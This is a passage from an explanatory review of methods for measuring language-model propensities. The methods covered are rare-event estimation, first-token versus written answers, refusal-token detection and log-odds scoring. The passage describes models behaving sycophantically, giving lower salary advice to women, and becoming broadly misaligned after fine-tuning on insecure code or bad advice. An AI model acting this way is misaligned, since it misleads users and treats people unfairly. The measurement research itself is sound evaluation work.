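where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. The loss has no value when q is zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities. A tester facing a real model wouldn't have those.

The formula also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Parulekar and Liu devised a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalise underestimates. When they penalised both errors about equally, their new method beat extrapolation in two of the three models and tied in the third. When they penalised underestimates much more, extrapolation did better because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer might prefer such a method for deciding whether to release a model, but perhaps not for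 deciding which of many alarms to investigate.

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with samples of internal activity, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter standard. If a tenth of the samples pass at each of six stages, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The estimate's accuracy depends on the fitted distribution that guides the copying, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit. All of these results concern single tokens from tiny models. Estimating how often a commercial assistant deceives its users would be much harder.

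### Estimates without access to probabilities

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but splitting a rare event into stages can also work on written answers. RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), requires only sending prompts and reading the replies. It turns a random vector of 200 numbers into a 40-token prompt, using a small open model's representation of its vocabulary. Small changes to the numbers produce related prompts, so the researchers can search near the prompts that came closest to causing a failure.

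In one run, the researchers estimated how often GPT-5.4 would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to one of these prompts. Of the first 1,000 prompts, the top tenth led to answers of at least 3,706 tokens. The researchers used those 100 as starting points for 900 new ones, keeping only changes that still led to answers above 3,706 tokens. About 131 of the resulting 1,000 prompts led to answers of at least 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.131, or 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimate was about 3 in 10,000 and required 3,700 prompts, whereas ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 to find ten such answers.

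Eshra and colleagues tested only excessive length and, for open models, repetition, which are failures of reliability more than alignment propensities. Both have a natural scale, which the method needs to tell which prompts are getting closer to failure. A yes-or-no label for deception would not provide this information before the first deceptive answer appeared. A judge's graded score might, provided that prompts producing mildly deceptive answers lie near those producing seriously deceptive ones.

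The estimates also describe artificial prompts. Replacing the small model that shapes the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use. The average of several runs agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they had no such check for much rarer events. RARETRAP can compare models on a common set of strange prompts, but it can't replace a forecast based on what users ask.

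### Using token probabilities to steady a count

When token probabilities are available, they can also reduce the noise in a sampled rate without changing what it measures. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Yes" 10% of the time and with "Well" otherwise, and its next token settles whether the answer is sycophantic. The answer is sycophantic 80% of the time after "Yes" and 2% of the time after "Well", so the overall rate is 9.8%. An ordinary count records a 1 or a 0 for each answer. Recording 0.80 or 0.02 instead, depending on the first word, keeps the average at 9.8% but cuts the variance by 38%. The model already computes these probabilities to pick its next token, so using them takes almost no extra compute.

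Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, extend this idea to every token in an answer. They choose a function φ, which they call a potential, that assigns a number to any unfinished text. It acts as a running guess at the final result. The estimate is

φ(empty text) + average over sampled answers of Σ (expected φ after the next token − current φ).

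When the answer ends, φ is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. For any fixed φ, the estimate is right on average. A perfect φ would give the exact probability that the finished answer will show the behaviour. Each term in the sum would then be zero, leaving φ(empty text), which is the true rate with no noise. Nobody knows the perfect φ, so researchers have to approximate it, and a poor approximation can increase the noise. To guard against this, Re and colleagues blend the new estimate with the ordinary one in the proportion that minimises the variance.

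The benefit depends heavily on the event. φ is easy to choose when estimating how often a particular sequence of words occurs, because the model's probabilities give the chance that it will complete the sequence from any point. In a test with GPT-2, the method needed no more than 1.3% of the computation that ordinary sampling would have used for the same precision on half of the 3,700 sequences that could be compared reliably. It also gave estimates for long sequences that never appeared in four million samples.

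When the event depends on the whole text, the researchers have to learn φ from the samples. They tested this on the readability of children's stories from a tiny model, with Dorman and colleagues' importance-sampling method as the baseline. The variance fell by about 12% for a typical readability band, equivalent to adding 900,000 stories to the original 6.7 million. Deception and power-seeking also depend on the whole answer, so their gains are more likely to be this modest than as large as those for word sequences. Behaviours expressed in stock phrases, as many refusals are, could benefit much more.

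## Do the probabilities of fixed answers match what the model writes?

Most tests based on fixed answers assume that the option with the highest probability is the one the model would choose in a written reply. Researchers can check this by reading the probabilities at the start of a reply, then letting the model write the reply and seeing which option it picks. The two methods agree closely for some models but differ on more than half of the questions for others.

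### The likeliest letter and the written answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the first-token and written answers of six chat models released in 2023. They used 414 survey questions about public issues and asked each question ten times with the options in different orders. The first-token answer was the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply. For the written answer, the model replied under greedy decoding, and a classifier identified which option the model had chosen. The classifier matched human labels 99% of the time.

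The model's most probable answer letter differed from its written answer on 66.2% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and on 13.3% for the largest (70 billion). Refusals caused many of these mismatches, because a model could decline to give an opinion in writing even though one letter was the most probable. But the smallest model refused at most 51.4% of the questions, so at least 14.8 percentage points of its mismatches had some other cause.

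One such cause is that chat models can begin a reply with a word other than the answer. Suppose a model begins with "Sure" 90% of the time, with C 6% of the time and with A 4% of the time. The first-token method records C, the more likely of the two letters. But if the model then chooses A in 80% of the replies that begin with "Sure", it chooses A in 76% of all replies.

For five of the six models, mismatches became less common as the instructions moved from "select ONE of the listed options" to asking for a reply that starts with a single letter. Showing the models a sample question and answer produced more mismatches than the strictest instructions did in five of the six models. The sample answer was C, and C then became the most likely letter on about 85% of questions for the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 32% under the strictest instructions. The model's written answers were spread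 more evenly, so a tester who looked only at the first token would have mistaken the effect of the example for the model's opinion.

The problem also affects questions of fact. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave four models four-option exam questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and told them to reply with a single letter. The last two columns below show how much a model's answer varied, measured as entropy in bits, when the researchers shuffled the options. Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two.

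| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written | Variation, first token | Variation, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |

The choice of method changes the ranking. Gemma comes last when the models are scored by first token, ten percentage points behind Llama 2 13B, but it is three points ahead of Llama 2 13B when they are scored by written answer.

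Two methods can produce the same overall score while giving different answers to individual questions. Mistral usually began its responses with a letter, as instructed, and its accuracy was almost the same under both methods. But the methods gave different answers to one question in ten, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

For the other three models, written answers were steadier when the options were reordered and when the questions contained typing errors or swapped words. Refusals might explain part of this, since a model that always refuses is perfectly consistent. Llama 2 7B refused all 895 questions on moral scenarios, while the first-token method recorded a letter for each of them. But Gemma rarely answered outside the given options, so refusals can't explain why its written answers were steadier.

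The researchers corrected the first-token method for each model's general bias towards particular letters. This helped, but for the two models with mismatch rates above 50%, the order of the options still affected the written answers less than the corrected first-token answers. Some models began their answers with a space or the word "Answer", so the researchers also tried reading a later token, but this made only a slight difference.

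Adding three options ("Refuse", "I don't know" and "No correct answer") changed up to nearly 70% of the first-token answers from the Llama 2 and Gemma models, far more than it changed their written answers. For Mistral, about 25% of both first-token and written answers changed.

Newer models tend to follow format instructions more reliably, and in Yao and colleagues' check, described earlier, the most likely letter nearly always matched the one the model wrote. The first-token method can therefore work well, but the mismatch rate varies so much with the model and the prompt that testers need to measure it each time.

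Even an almost certain first token may reveal little about the rest of the reply. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied how models begin their answers to school maths problems, typically with a word such as "First" or "Let". Google's Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. Kim and No then forced the model to begin with its 20th most likely token, which it would otherwise choose about three times in ten million. Its accuracy barely changed, from 96.66% with the most likely token to 96.63%.

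The opening mattered more for some other models. The same change lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points for Qwen3.6 27B and by 15 for the base version of Gemma 4 31B. These tests measured correctness, not a propensity, and a word like "First" does very little to determine what the model writes next. A first token is a useful proxy only when it largely determines the behaviour, as a single answer letter does if the model then stops.

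### Recognising a refusal from its first words

Refusal seems well suited to this approach because chat models tend to begin refusals with stock phrases. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use these phrases to estimate, without generating a reply, how likely a model is to refuse. For each model family, they list the tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "I" (from "I cannot") and "As" (from "As an AI"). They add up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the reply and convert the total to log-odds. If "I" has a probability of 0.70 and "As" has 0.15, the total is 0.85 and the score is 1.73. A score above 0 means refusal openings have more than half the probability. Arditi and colleagues use the score to filter prompts and to compare changes to a model quickly, but they regard generating and judging a full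 reply as the most accurate method. The score misses refusals with unusual openings and, like the GradShield score, counts helpful replies that begin with "I".

A longer phrase should produce fewer false alarms. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use the log-probability of "I can't" at the start of the reply. To check this measure, they had a small Llama 3.2 model answer 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and labelled each full reply. The model refused 32% of the prompts, and the phrase accounted for about 88% of the refusals. But its log-probability separated refusals from other replies with an AUROC of only 0.764.

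The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that the model refused has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt that it answered, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The log-probability of "I can't" puts about one in four pairs of refused and answered prompts in the wrong order. If the scores in both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread, the best cut-off would classify only about 69% of a balanced sample correctly.

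The two figures are compatible because the 88% covers only the refusals, while the AUROC also depends on the prompts the model answered. Suppose "I can't" has a probability of 0.3 on one prompt, but the model answers because another opening is more likely. On a second prompt, the phrase has a probability of 0.2, and the model refuses with "I'm sorry". The answered prompt then scores higher than the refused one.

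Habibi and colleagues also report that the log-probability of the phrase was low even on prompts the model refused, which is harder to reconcile with the 88%. They fitted a simple model to predict this log-probability, and in two of their three main data sets the cut-offs that best separated refusals from answers were around −28, a probability of less than one in a trillion. A language model that regularly begins its refusals with a phrase should give that phrase a much higher probability. The cut-offs apply to predicted values, which may account for some of the difference. The phrase may also have appeared later in some refusals, where a score taken at the start of the reply would miss it.

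Developers can make the signal clearer by training it into the model. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to begin every reply with one of two special tokens, one marking a refusal and the other an answer. They then had a judge model label the replies to 1,000 questions that the trained model should refuse and 379 that it should answer.

| First token | Judged a refusal | Judged an answer |
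|---|---|---|
| Refusal token | 1,019 | 29 |
| Answer token | 46 | 277 |

The token and the judge's label differed on 75 of these 1,371 replies, or 5.5%. As with Mistral's exam answers, many of the errors cancelled out, so the refusal rate was 76.4% according to the tokens and 77.7% according to the judge. Errors were more frequent when the token indicated an answer. The judge found a refusal in 14% of those replies, while it agreed with 97% of the tokens that indicated a refusal.

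Some of the disagreement concerns what counts as a refusal. Many of the 29 replies in the top row opened with a disclaimer, for example that an AI has no personal opinions, and then summarised what experts or the public think. Jain and colleagues consider this an appropriate response to such questions. The judge also made mistakes. On 150 replies from a related model, it matched human labels about 91% of the time, and nearly all its errors were qualified replies it should have marked as refusals. The token may therefore be more accurate than the table suggests.

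A refusal token can identify most refusals correctly even when its probability is a poor estimate of how often the model refuses. Jain and colleagues measured a calibration error, the average gap between the predicted refusal rate and the rate of refusals in the replies, of 27 percentage points. Rescaling the probabilities to the range of refusal rates the model could reach reduced the gap to 13 points, and softening the probabilities with a temperature of 2 reduced it to 8.

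### Option order and the choice between log-odds and rates

A forced-choice item can also measure a preference for an option's position. Kelkar and colleagues showed every question in both orders because of Gemma 2 27B's 93% bias towards option A. This keeps the bias from raising or lowering the average sycophancy rate, but it doesn't recover the information lost to the bias. If a model chose A on 93% of items shown in both orders, its sycophancy rate would have to lie between 43% and 57%, whatever its tendency to agree with users. Gemma's rate was 59.7%, slightly outside that range, so the 93% must come from a somewhat different measurement.

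Log-odds handle this problem better. Suppose a model's leaning towards the user's opinion adds 1 to the log-odds of the sycophantic option, and its bias towards A adds 4 to the log-odds of whichever option is labelled A. The log-odds of the sycophantic option are then 5 when it is A and −3 when it is B. Their average is 1, which is the leaning with the bias removed. The model picks A both times, so its sycophancy rate is 50%. If the leaning doubled to 2, the average log-odds would double too, but the rate would still be 50%. Averaging removes the bias exactly only if the bias is the same size in both orders.

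Kelkar and colleagues report both measures for the vectors they used to reduce sycophancy, and the results look different depending on the measure. The table shows the change each vector produced, with rates in percentage points.

| Vector | Gemma 2, log-odds | Gemma 2, rate | Qwen 3, log-odds | Qwen 3, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Sceptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
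| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Average role effect as a share of the purpose-built effect | 68% | 103% | 98% | 62% |

On Qwen, the role vectors change the log-odds nearly as much as the purpose-built vector does, but they change the rate much less. On Gemma, they change the rate nearly as much as the purpose-built vector does, but the log-odds much less. The two measures differ most for the judge vector on Qwen, which has 86% of the purpose-built vector's effect on the log-odds but only 21% of its effect on the rate.

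The measures diverge because any drop in an item's log-odds lowers the average, but the rate falls only if Qwen's choice changes. Qwen began with average log-odds of 3 in favour of the sycophantic option. If the log-odds on one item fell from 6 to 4, the probability of the sycophantic option would drop only from 99.8% to 98.2%, and Qwen would still choose it.

The log-odds also responded to changes unrelated to scepticism. Ten random vectors of the same strength lowered Qwen's log-odds by 0.76 on average, but its sycophancy rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Some of the apparent success on Qwen may therefore be a general effect of disturbing the model.

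Neither the log-odds nor the rate measures how sycophantic the models are in conversation. Kelkar and colleagues note that they compared only the two answer letters, without checking how much of the total probability those letters received, and that they did not systematically test free-form replies. The log-odds are better for detecting a small change in a model with a strong position bias, while the rate is closer to what the model would choose on the test itself.

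### Scoring replies that the model never wrote

Researchers can compare the probabilities that a model gives to prepared replies, without having it choose a letter or write anything. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* compared the probabilities of a sycophantic reply and a non-sycophantic one in 38 languages and on 33 topics, with more than 1.1 million test cases across six models. This method avoids having to judge garbled text in languages that the models have seen little of.

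The preference for sycophantic replies was stronger in languages with little training data. For Mistral 7B, the share of prompts on which the sycophantic reply scored higher rose from 28% in well-resourced languages to 57% in languages almost absent from assistant training, such as Khmer and Lao. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 24% to 35%.

However, a poor grasp of the language can also affect this measure. A model that understood nothing of a language might favour the sycophantic reply about half the time, so a rise from 28% towards 50% could mean that the model has become more sycophantic, or only that it can no longer tell the replies apart. In some languages the figure passed 70% on dangerous topics, which is harder to explain by poor comprehension, although a consistent difference in wording between the two kinds of reply could also produce it. Scoring the same replies after an unrelated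 prompt would help to separate these explanations, because any preference that remained could not be a response to the user's opinion.

The study also acknowledges the method's limits. The method measures a fixed preference between two texts, so it can't show what a user would receive, or whether a model that first disagrees would give in when the user persists. It couldn't be used on commercial models, and the computation it required limited the study to models with at most 24 billion parameters. The result is good evidence that models treat the two replies differently across languages, but not that a Khmer speaker would receive sycophantic answers 57% of the time.

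### What happens when the model can decline to choose

A forced choice can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models can behave less safely when a question offers no way to decline, and that adding an option to decline largely restores refusal in several models.

The same design decision affects research on whether models act on the values they profess. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this in 24 models. To find a model's stated preferences, they asked it to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. To find its revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 detailed dilemmas in which it had to choose between two actions that reflected different values. They ranked the 16 values by each method and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is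 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

They then varied whether the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed for | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings |
|---|---|
| Neither kind of preference | Varied widely between models (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
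| Stated preferences only | Higher for most models (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Both kinds | Near zero or negative for many models |

Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions removes comparisons in which the model has no firm view, and the remaining ones match its choices in the dilemmas better. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well makes the match worse, because many models then choose them so often that few decisive choices remain to rank. A correlation near zero in the last row may mean only that these models rarely choose a side, so it doesn't show that they act against their stated values.

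The format can also change conclusions about more capable models. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models matched their stated values more closely when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58), but there was no clear relationship in the other two formats (−0.20 and −0.04).

Mahajan and colleagues recommend measuring neutrality instead of discarding neutral answers. In the abstract comparisons, between 48% and 100% of answers were neutral, depending on the model. If a model answers "it depends" nine times out of ten, a ranking based on the remaining answers describes very little of its behaviour. Forcing it to choose in the other nine cases produces preferences that it might never express to a user.

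A stable score on fixed options can still miss a behaviour that appears in more realistic tasks. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) tested for social bias by telling models to take on an identity, such as a woman or a migrant, before answering MMLU questions. In a side test with Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the options by log-likelihood gave steadier results than having the model write a letter, with average standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.020 respectively. But the MMLU questions revealed almost no bias under either method. In the main experiment, which used written letters, only 2 of 720 comparisons between identities remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

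The results were very different when the user had the identity instead and asked what salary to request in a job interview. The suggested salaries differed significantly between identities in 111 of 400 comparisons (28%), and the figures were often lower for women than for men. Chance would produce about 20 such differences at the 5% significance level. Both experiments used written answers, so the difference comes from the task, not the scoring method. Scoring the exam questions more precisely would not have revealed the biased salary advice.

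### When a proxy is good enough

The accuracy a proxy needs depends on how common the behaviour is and how small a difference the tester wants to detect. When the behaviour is rare, a proxy's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as a judge model's can. Jain and colleagues' refusal token came within about one percentage point of the judge's overall refusal rate, but it disagreed with the judge on 5.5% of individual replies, so it could not reliably measure a one-point difference between two models.

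Testers can estimate the error by generating full replies to a random sample of the prompts, judging them, and comparing each verdict with the proxy. If 300 replies produce no disagreements, the true disagreement rate is probably below 1%. Testers have to compare reply by reply because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For a rare behaviour, the sample should also include prompts with high proxy scores, because a random sample may contain no cases of it.

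For lettered questions, it also helps to report the total probability that the reply starts with one of the offered letters. If that probability is low, a score based only on the letters is a poor guide to what the model writes. Showing the options in every order, or at least in both orders when there are two, prevents a bias toward one position from being mistaken for a propensity.

Comparing models requires more care than tracking one model, because a proxy's error rate can differ between models. On the same exam questions, the first token and the written answer disagreed 10% of the time for one model and 57% for another, enough to change the ranking. Within a single model, a proxy can work well as a first filter. Jain and colleagues chose a cut-off for refusing from the special tokens alone, with one run of the network per prompt, and then tested it on full replies. The cut-off raised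 the combined accuracy score, which balances correct and mistaken refusals, from 0.935 to 0.946.

A successful check applies only to the model, prompt format and language tested. Researchers need to repeat it for models that reason before they answer and after further training, which can change how a model words its replies.

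## Where probabilities and text disagree in fine-tuned and reasoning models

Further training and written reasoning can each make the probability of a fixed answer an unreliable guide to what a model writes. After further training, a log-probability margin and a judge model can give different results for which of two models became worse. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer can change as it writes out its reasoning.

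### Insecure code and the same code as teaching material

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and found that wrong advice about health, law or car repair caused more misalignment than insecure code.

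Nadaf repeated the comparison between the two versions of the code on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The main measure was a log-probability margin, averaged over 195 pairs of prepared answers to 75 questions, with one misaligned and one aligned answer in each pair. Both answers came from models already misaligned by bad advice, which reduces differences in style. Before training, the average margin was about −79 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the model strongly favoured the aligned answers.

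Nadaf first used the margin's gradient to predict how a single training step would change the margin. The first step of Adam, a standard training method, moves every weight by the same small amount in whichever direction reduces the error on the training data.

The first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the teaching material. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared, but it was in this direction for 69% of the questions and is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.0001).

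Other data had larger effects. The table shows how closely each first step followed the direction that raises the margin fastest, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (exactly).

| Training data | Match with the margin's steepest rise |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| The same code as teaching material | 0.0178 |
| Secure code | 0.0182 |
| Harmless conversations | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code paired with the wrong requests | 0.0316 |
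| A random direction | 0.000003 |

Harmless conversations pushed the margin up more than insecure code did, so a dataset's effect on the margin is a poor sign of whether the data is bad. Comparing the two versions of the same code avoids this problem, because most of their shared effect on the margin cancels out.

Nadaf then trained the model three times on each version and measured the margin at six points, from step 20 to step 375. Across questions, the predicted effect of the first step correlated with the later movement of the margin at 0.77 to 0.80. The first step's predicted effect can therefore be used to predict which questions' margins will move most, but not which dataset does more harm, because the prediction from one version of the code forecast the movement under the other nearly as well.

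Nadaf collected 400 written answers to eight standard questions from each run and had a judge model score them for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The table combines the three runs on each version at step 375.

| | Before training | Insecure code | Teaching material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the margin (nats) | | 39.5 | 35.0 |
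| Misaligned answers | 0 of 400 | 47 of 1,200 (3.9%) | 87 of 1,200 (7.3%) |
| Average alignment score (0 to 100) | 94 | 86 | 79 |
| Average coherence score (0 to 100) | 93 | 94 | 86 |

The margin rose in both groups, slightly more for insecure code, but the rates from judged answers were generally higher for the teaching material. Including an earlier check at step 180, the rates for single runs ranged from 1.8 to 5.2% for insecure code and from 4.5 to 8.0% for the teaching material.

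The reversal is also uncertain. Three of the eight questions never produced a misaligned answer, and a single question dominated the results for every run. For the insecure-code run with a rate of 5.2%, plausible values therefore ranged from 0 to 15%.

### The judge's clustered scores

Nadaf trusts the margin more than the rate partly because the judge used few different scores. It gave more than four fifths of 2,100 answers from another model either a 20, which counts as misaligned, or a 30, which does not. Nadaf could not have averaged the judge's possible scores weighted by their probabilities, as Domingues and colleagues do, because the judge wrote its scores one digit at a time and the calculation would have turned an 85 into an 8.

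Clustered scores explain little in this case, though they are a good reason to distrust small differences between strongly misaligned models. The 2,100 answers came from a model with an average alignment score of 34, close to the cut-off. The models trained on code averaged between 77 and 89, so most of their scores must have been well above it. The models trained on teaching material also had lower average scores than those trained on insecure code, and averages don't depend on a cut-off. This may be partly because the models trained on teaching material wrote less coherent answers, which the judge could have given lower alignment scores as well.

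Misalignment rates of a few percent are hard to interpret. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports that after training on two sets of harmless preferences, one of them about aesthetics, 5.9% and 4.5% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. Nadaf's rates fall in the same range, so they may partly reflect side effects of training on almost any data.

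### An early signal or the wrong quantity

The margin may reflect a real change that was too small for the judge to detect. The difference between the two versions of the code was consistent across most questions and appeared both in the first step and in the later rise of the margin.

Some evidence from more strongly misaligned models supports this. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. All three favoured prewritten misaligned answers more than the original model did, and 27 to 35% of the answers they wrote were misaligned. Haseeb and Tahir then restored the original output of a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and tested the models on nine prompts.

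| | Medical | Sports | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the misalignment rate, five heads restored (percentage points) | 16 | 31 | 38 |
| Fall in the margin per token, three of those heads restored (nats) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

The two measures rank the models in the same order, but there are only three models, and Haseeb and Tahir warn that their margin "does not directly estimate generated misalignment".

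The other possibility, which one of Nadaf's experiments supports, is that the margin measures something that does not determine what the model writes. Training on bad examples from four subjects raised the average log-probability of the prepared misaligned answers by 128 nats, and training on harmless examples from the same number of subjects raised it by 115. The judge rated 27% of the model's answers as misaligned after training on the bad examples and 1% after training on the harmless ones. So the prepared misaligned answers can become much more probable even when the model almost never writes a misaligned answer of its own.

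The full margin, which subtracts the rise in the aligned answers, differed by 6.3 nats between these two models. That is not much more than the 4.5 nats between the two versions of the code, where the judged answers went the other way. The questions were not identical in the two experiments, but a gap of a few nats doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in behaviour.

Nadaf did not identify why the margin rises under every kind of training, but answer length may be part of the reason. Answers that were clearly misaligned tended to be long, so Nadaf allowed the two answers in a pair to differ by up to 96 tokens. If the misaligned answer is 60 tokens longer and training makes every token 0.5 nats more likely, the margin rises by 30 nats even though the model hasn't come to favour misalignment. At that length, a difference of only 0.075 nats per token between the two versions of the code would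 be enough to produce the gap of 4.5 nats.

Written answers to more questions would help to decide between these explanations. Nadaf could have the judge score answers to all 75 questions used for the margin. If insecure code then produced more misaligned answers than the teaching material, the margin would have been an early signal. If the teaching material still produced more, with a narrow range of uncertainty, the margin would be a poor guide to this model's behaviour.

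Some of the questions should also resemble the training data, because a low rate of misaligned answers on standard questions can hide a strong tendency. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to answer inside a pair of tags. On ordinary questions, at most 1% of their answers were misaligned. When the same questions included the tag instruction, the rate was between 12 and 23%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that versions of GPT-4o trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when the prompt looked like a coding task. Nadaf's two groups might differ more clearly on such prompts.

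The most direct test is to change the training data according to a probability-based score and see whether the written answers change. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model that gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time after training on bad career advice. They sampled the model's answers, had a judge score them, and used gradients to estimate how much each training example had raised the probability of the worse answers relative to the better ones.

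| Training data removed | Misalignment rate after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the most estimated influence | about 40% |
| The 20% with the least estimated influence | almost 55% |

Paulo and colleagues retrained the model 12 times for each filtered dataset, so these differences are unlikely to come from one lucky run. Their results show that gradients of answer probabilities can predict changes in judged text. But the experiments used the model's own answers and started with a model that misbehaved often, so they don't show that Nadaf's prepared pairs would work as well.

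A similar experiment could rank the insecure-code examples by their effect on Nadaf's margin, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain. If the margin rose less but the misalignment rate stayed the same, the margin would be the wrong quantity to watch. Nadaf came close to such a test by adding a line to the training prompts that made the bad behaviour unsurprising. This reduced the first training step's effect on the margin, but Nadaf did not go on to train the model fully and check its answers.

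Experiments like these also have to control for the length of the training answers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately and permanently, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further bad examples could misalign the model again.

### Averaging over possible reasoning

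A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it could write many different versions. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over all of them, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) sets out:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning),

where the sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning. This generally differs from the probability that the model gives the answer when it does no reasoning.

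Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model's reasoning can take only two paths.

| Reasoning | Probability of this path | Probability of "Sydney" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls where the parliament sits | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Starts from the user's claim | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.299 |

The model agrees with the user about 30% of the time. If it had to answer at once, it might give "Sydney" a probability of only 0.05, so measuring the probability straight after the prompt would underestimate the rate by a factor of six. Greedy decoding would follow the more likely path and show no sycophancy. Measuring the probability at the end of a single sampled path would give either 0.02 or 0.95, both far from the true rate. The weighted average of the log-odds over the paths corresponds to a probability of 0.14, which is also too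 low.

### When the lean towards the user appears

*Sycophantic Anchors* traced this process in four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In each test, the user described a worry or personal connection, asked a multiple-choice science question and suggested a wrong answer. The study kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without this pressure.

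In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lived in a village destroyed by a tsunami asked which events are most common where tectonic plates meet. The user suggested tidal waves and sedimentation, but the right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the study added the words "the answer is" and compared the probabilities of the two options. After four sentences, the right answer was more than 200 times as probable as the wrong one, a log ratio of 5.4. The fifth sentence mentioned the destroyed village and leaned towards the user's suggestion. The log ratio then fell to −2.4, which made the wrong answer 11 times as probable as the right one.

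Measured before the fifth sentence, the probability of the right answer would have been close to 1. That measurement describes what the model would say if someone interrupted it there, but doesn't account for what it might write if it continued.

The study therefore also sampled 20 continuations from each sentence boundary. It called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic responses contained a sentence with an effect of this size, compared with 13% of the correct ones. The anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning, so the model often settled on the user's answer early, but after the point where a tester would read the probability.

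The claim that sycophancy builds up gradually is based on the classifiers described earlier, not on answer probabilities. The classifiers did somewhat better than chance at the end of the prompt, so part of the tendency may already be present by then. The study also used only multiple-choice questions, and the Llama-based model judged its own answers.

The tsunami example also doesn't show that reasoning makes a model more sycophantic overall. The study selected that response because it ended in agreement, so the model had to move towards the user's answer at some point. In the Sydney example, the chance of ending on "Sydney" starts at 0.30, then moves to 0.95 on one path and 0.02 on the other. Anyone who looked only at sycophantic responses would mostly see that chance rise, even though its average, weighted by how likely each path is, stays at 0.30.

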